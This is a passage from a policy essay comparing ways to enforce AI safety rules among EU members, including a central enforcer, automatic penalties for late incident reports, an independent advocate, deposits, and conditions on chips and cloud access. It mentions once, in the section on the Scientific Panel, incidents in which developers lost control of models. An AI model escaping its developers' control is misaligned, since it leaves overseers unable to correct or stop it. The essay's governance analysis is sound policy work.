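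Compliance is also hard to verify. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Assessors working inside the companies could help, but so far developers decide whether to admit them.

### Whether a central body would be captured or defied

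Critics of central enforcement worry that companies need to win over only one regulator instead of 27. The bank study suggests that central enforcement can instead reduce favouritism, since national supervisors favoured large banks and the ECB removed the bias. But the ECB can compare the many banks it supervises across countries, whereas the AI Office deals with a handful of frontier developers and gets much of its information from them. Outside experts could reduce that dependence. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on how the Commission appoints independent experts and obtains access to models.

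Governments also fear losing more control than they agreed to. In a 2019 judgment about a German development bank, the EU's highest court held that the ECB had exclusive charge of banking supervision, even for the smaller banks that national authorities still supervised day to day. Anzini (2019), in *What Role is left for National Authorities within the Single Supervisory Mechanism?*, found the court's reasoning unconvincing. A founding agreement for an AI enforcer could reserve certain companies to national authorities more explicitly, and could put national staff on the central teams. But the ECB's teams were more lenient when they included more domestic supervisors, so including national staff would make enforcement somewhat less strict.

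Retaliation is a harder problem. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A joint enforcer at least makes it harder to single out one government for punishment, and a country that would back down alone may hold out as one of 27 members. But that country could also lobby the enforcer to back down on everyone's behalf.

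### Fixed penalties for missed deadlines

The Pact's "automatic" fines were never fully automatic, because somebody first had to decide that a government had not done enough. A penalty can be fully automatic only if the breach is something anyone can count.

The EU's carbon market enforces its rules with a fixed penalty. Every year, factories and power stations must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. For each missing allowance they pay €100, adjusted for inflation, and still owe the allowance. Companies have generally covered more than 99 per cent of emissions on time, but this is weaker evidence that the penalty works than it seems, since buying an allowance has usually been cheaper than paying the penalty. In 2013 the EU's highest court ruled that two Swedish paper mills had to pay because they missed the deadline, even though they owned enough allowances,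 and that national judges could not reduce the amount. This approach is harsh on honest mistakes but leaves little to dispute.

For AI, incident reporting is the easiest duty to enforce with fixed penalties. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, so a regulator could charge a fixed amount for each day a report is late. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2026 would set civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, which still leaves an official to choose the amount. A flat sum would also burden smaller companies more. A report 30 days late would cost at most $7.5 million, which is 1.5 per cent of yearly revenue for a developer earning $500 million but only 0.075 per cent for one earning $10 billion. A penalty based on a percentage of revenue would be fairer and would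 deter the larger company more.

Governments also miss deadlines that are easy to check. In June 2026, ten months after the deadline, 18 of the 27 EU members had not yet named both of the authorities that the AI Act requires. A small weekly charge, set as a share of national income, would have applied to all 18 without any member having to accuse another of bad faith.

The amounts in the example are small because each duty is narrow. Suppose failing to pass on incident reports saves a small member 0.3 and the large one 3, and the penalty is charged 90 per cent of the time. Penalties of about 0.33 and 3.3 are then enough, whereas a flat penalty of 1 would deter only the small member. Penalties for withholding reports do not remove what a member can gain by being lax in other ways, such as receiving every report on time and then doing nothing about it.

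A penalty for lateness may also lead a company not to report at all. Once the deadline has passed, the company does better to report only if the late fee is less than the penalty for hiding the incident multiplied by the chance of exposure. If that chance is 5 per cent, the penalty for hiding has to be more than 20 times the late fee. A higher chance of exposure reduces this multiple, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, which could make exposure more likely.

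Companies and governments would then argue about what counts as an incident. The EU's criteria for a "serious incident" were still partly unspecified in early 2026, and a lenient authority could accept almost any excuse for classifying an accident as minor. Automatic penalties need a precise definition that the member applying it cannot change on its own.

### An advocate with a duty to bring cases

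For vaguer duties, somebody has to decide whether there has been a breach. Splitting that work between separate bodies could make it harder to drop a case quietly. Dermine and Larch propose this for the EU's budget rules, where the Commission's political role conflicts with its duty to enforce. At a minimum, they would give the Commission's technical staff more independence from the commissioners. A more radical version would hand part of the assessment to the European Fiscal Board or to a group of national budget watchdogs. They also want the EU's courts to hear more of these disputes, but they don't go as far as Olivier Blanchard and colleagues, who propose that judges decide whether a country's budget complied.

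The EU already has such an advocate in criminal law. The European Public Prosecutor's Office, which began work in June 2021, investigates fraud against the EU budget and brings cases before national courts. It generally must open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a crime within its remit, and a minister cannot order it to stop. At the end of 2024 it had 2,666 active investigations, with estimated damage of almost €25 billion. These figures are evidence that it brings cases, but they don't measure whether fraud has fallen.

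AI has the beginnings of a similar body. The AI Act's Scientific Panel consists of independent experts, mostly academics, who serve in a personal capacity. The European Commission records that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. A simple majority of the panel can send the AI Office an alert about a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The alert lets the Commission demand information, evaluate the model or require changes, but the Commission does not have to do any of these.

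A modest reform would require the Commission to open a case within, say, 60 days of an alert or publish its reasons for refusing. A stronger one would let the panel take the case to court itself. Both reforms deal with cases against developers, so an advocate against lax governments would need a separate mandate. Giving the panel that mandate might conflict with its existing work. Under the regulation published on EUR-Lex, national authorities can also ask the panel for help with enforcement, and they might not ask if the experts could later use what they learned to accuse them.

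In the example, suppose an advocate must bring every case that monitors detect, and judges uphold four-fifths of them. The chance of a penalty becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for every member. The fine needed to deter the large member drops from 600 to 150. For a small member it rises from 12 to 15, because its partners used to punish every violation they detected, whereas judges reject some cases.

Governments may see an advocate with a duty to prosecute as a loss of sovereignty, since they could no longer settle a dispute privately or drop a case because of a crisis elsewhere. The duty could also fill the courts with trivial breaches. The agreement could limit the advocate to serious or repeated failures and let judges postpone a penalty in an emergency. These officials would still have discretion, but they would have to explain publicly how they used it. Reluctant governments may still stay out.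 When the European prosecutor began work, five EU members did not take part, including Hungary and Poland, which were then in long disputes with the EU over the independence of their courts.

### Deposits and benefits that a member can lose

A fine is worth little if nobody collects it, and most of Ireland's data protection fines haven't been collected. If a member or company has paid a deposit, the enforcer already has the money, and the payer has to argue for its return.

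No government ever had to pay one of the Pact's original deposits, so they don't show how well this works. The EU has more experience with withholding its own funds. Dermine and Larch note that the budget-discipline conditions on EU funds once applied only to one fund for poorer countries but now cover most regional funding, and so nearly every member. Those wider powers were still untested in 2023.

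A separate law protects the EU budget against failures in the rule of law. In December 2022, ministers used it to freeze about €6.3 billion intended for Hungary. Hungary changed some laws, but not enough to get that money released, and it permanently lost about €1 billion of it at the end of 2024. So the EU could withhold money from a government, even though it could not fine one for its deficit. But in December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion of other frozen funds a day before a summit at which Hungary was threatening to veto decisions on Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions by reforming its courts, but many members of the European Parliament suspected a bargain.

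In the AI version, members could pay a yearly deposit into a common fund, share supercomputers on which their researchers and start-ups could train models, or do both. A member whose authority failed an independent review would lose its deposit or its computing time for the following year.

The payments could also go to regulators. Bova and colleagues, who studied private regulators of AI companies, point out that a flat payment to every regulator changes nothing if the government can't tell careful regulators from careless ones, because cheap, ineffective checking remains more profitable. They propose withholding payment from regulators that miss violations, which requires the government to keep some experts of its own to find those violations. They also warn that very generous payments can encourage too much regulation where the risks are low. An international fund could pay national AI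 authorities on the same terms.

Suppose a reviewer must approve each deposit refund and catches half of all lax members, whatever their size. If a small member gains 6 from being lax and the large member gains 60, deposits of 12 and 120 cancel those gains on average. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, a small member that always complies gives up only 0.36 a year in interest, and the large member 3.6. The threat of losing access to shared computing power is less likely to deter the large member. If access is worth 20 to each member, a 50 per cent chance of losing it means an average loss of 10, which is more than a small member's gain but far less than the large member's.

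Withholding money can make a weak authority weaker, which is a serious objection when the original problem was a lack of inspectors. The fund could instead spend that country's money on sending it inspectors from other members. The government would lose control of the money, but people in the country would still get the protection. A rich government might not care about losing the money, so the large member's deposit has to be big enough to matter to it.

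### Conditions on chips and cloud computing

Countries that supply advanced AI chips can block sales to countries that don't enforce a safety standard. So far governments have used this power mainly for national security. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan introduced related limits on chipmaking machines in 2023. Each government writes and enforces its own rules, so the controls lack shared enforcement, much like the AI safety standards they might one day support.

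The results have been uneven. A US congressional committee reported in October 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had bought $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. Much of this was legal, partly because the three countries' rules differed, and foreign suppliers could sell to some Chinese companies that American suppliers could not. This difference gave American suppliers the same complaint that lax enforcement abroad would have, though it doesn't prove that enforcement was lax.

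Smuggling tests enforcement more directly. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody tracks chips after their first sale. The American agency responsible for export controls had one officer covering Southeast Asia and Australia.

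Several governments along the trade routes became stricter in 2025. In February, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. In June, Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers, and in July Malaysia began to require permits for exports of advanced American AI chips. American pressure probably contributed to these steps. They don't show how often the three governments inspected shipments or what share of smuggled chips they stopped.

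The United States then loosened its own controls. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell a weaker chip in China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December President Trump said it would allow sales of a more powerful one for 25 per cent. A government that sells exceptions to its own security rules might also sell exceptions to safety conditions. A supplier can also use its power for other purposes. The 2026 American order denying foreign nationals access to two Anthropic models affected allies as well as rivals.

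Access to cloud computing is easier to withdraw than access to chips. A chip keeps working for years after delivery, so a country that can't get new ones falls behind only gradually. If everyone else's computing power doubles yearly, after one year the country has half of what it would have had, and after two years a quarter. A cloud company can close an account the same day. It can also see how much computing a customer uses, though not always what for, and a customer can conceal its identity by renting through a company registered elsewhere. Conditions on chips alone would miss developers who rent them abroad.

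For a small member that imports all its chips, access to them might be worth 24, so a 25 per cent chance of losing it would cancel a gain of 6. A large member that designs most of its own chips might value foreign supplies at 40, and even the certainty of losing them would not cancel its gain of 60. If that member is also the main supplier, the others can't use this mechanism against it.

Restrictions also give a country a reason to build its own chip industry, and once it has one, the threat no longer works. A country that has something the suppliers need can also retaliate. The agreement could limit both problems by letting a member regain access as soon as it passed an independent review, and by requiring several supplier countries to agree before cutting anyone off. But giving more suppliers a veto would make it easier for a friendly one to protect a lax member.

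### How the mechanisms compare

Market-access conditions belong in the comparison too, although they share several weaknesses with conditions on chips.

| Mechanism | Can anyone show the breach? | Who must act? | Does it hurt a large member? | Exception most likely to weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central enforcer | Needs evidence about companies, not governments | The central body | Yes, if the member accepts the body | Activities outside its remit, such as testing before release |
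| Automatic penalties | Yes, for dates and counts | Nobody, once the rule is in force | Only if the amount grows with size | A narrow definition of an incident |
| Independent advocate | No easier than before | The advocate, then judges | More often than when governments judge one another | Vague excuses that judges accept |
| Deposits and conditional benefits | Depends on the reviewer | The reviewer, before each refund | Deposits can, shared computing probably not | Refunds in exchange for votes |
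| Chip and cloud conditions | Hard after resale or through rented computers | Supplier countries | Hardly, if it makes its own | Licences for favoured buyers |
| Market-access conditions | Hard for vague duties | Every importing member | Sometimes, but it can retaliate | Products that buyers can't replace |

None of the six mechanisms does well on all four questions. Automatic penalties do best on proof and on the need for a decision, but they cover only the simplest duties. Central enforcement does the most to address the large member's laxity, but it requires that member's consent. Chip conditions need no new institution, but they are the least useful against the countries with the most advanced AI.

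### Combinations that fill the gaps

A central enforcer and an independent advocate would work well together. In the example, central supervision of frontier developers reduces what the large member gains by being lax from 60 to 6. The advocate raises the chance that any remaining laxity is penalized from 0.1 to 0.4. The fine needed to deter the large member therefore falls from 600 to 6/0.4 = 15, the same as for a small member. If each member had paid 15 in advance, the enforcer wouldn't have to collect the fine.

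The advocate would also compensate if the central body relied on dialogue for too long, and the central body would supply technical evidence that the advocate could not gather alone. Automatic penalties would support both by keeping reports on time, and the advocate could use those reports to find authorities that learned of serious incidents and did nothing.

Reviews of national authorities should concentrate on AI companies just outside the central enforcer's remit, because risky lending moved to banks just outside the ECB's remit after it took over supervision of the large ones. For countries that refuse to join, conditions on access to chips, cloud computing and markets are more useful than deposits, which only work on countries that have paid them.

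This combination still requires the large member to agree to join. It might do so if the central body started with a few shared duties, such as incident reporting and model security, and gave it a say in appointing the reviewers, though not in their findings. Euro-area governments agreed to the ECB's supervisory role in 2012, during a crisis that had made the damage from lax bank supervision obvious. A serious AI accident could similarly persuade governments to agree, but the agreement would then come too late to prevent that accident.

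### What a first trial could measure

A small group of EU members could test parts of this before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. They could begin by inspecting AI hiring tools, with the companies' agreement. They could also pay a modest deposit, which they would lose if their authorities missed fixed deadlines. A team independent of the governments would run the reviews.

The most informative experiment would copy the ECB's mixed teams. The organisers would randomly assign each inspection to either an all-domestic team or one that included foreign inspectors. Otherwise, governments might invite foreign inspectors only to the easy cases. If domestic teams found breaches in 30 per cent of systems and mixed teams in 50 per cent, a trial with about 93 inspections of each kind would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

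Comparing the results of mixed and domestic teams could help separate favouritism from a lack of skill, which outsiders usually can't do. If mixed teams found more breaches than domestic teams only at large domestic companies, the domestic inspectors had probably been protecting those companies. If they found more everywhere, the domestic inspectors probably needed training. Later complaints and accidents would show whether the extra breaches were real or whether foreign inspectors had misunderstood local practice. The loss of information under the ECB suggests that they might.

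If companies are charged for late incident reports, the organisers would need to track the total number of reports as well as the share that arrive on time. If punctuality improved while the total fell sharply, companies might be hiding incidents to avoid the charge. Planting the same test report with each authority could show how long each one takes to respond.

Such a trial would probably attract few of the laxest governments and perhaps no country with a leading AI developer. It could therefore show whether the mechanism works on members that accept it, but not whether the United States or China would accept it. The organisers could learn a little about that by asking governments for a commitment that is harder to accept than a deposit, such as agreeing in advance to publish the reviewers' findings, and recording which governments refuse.
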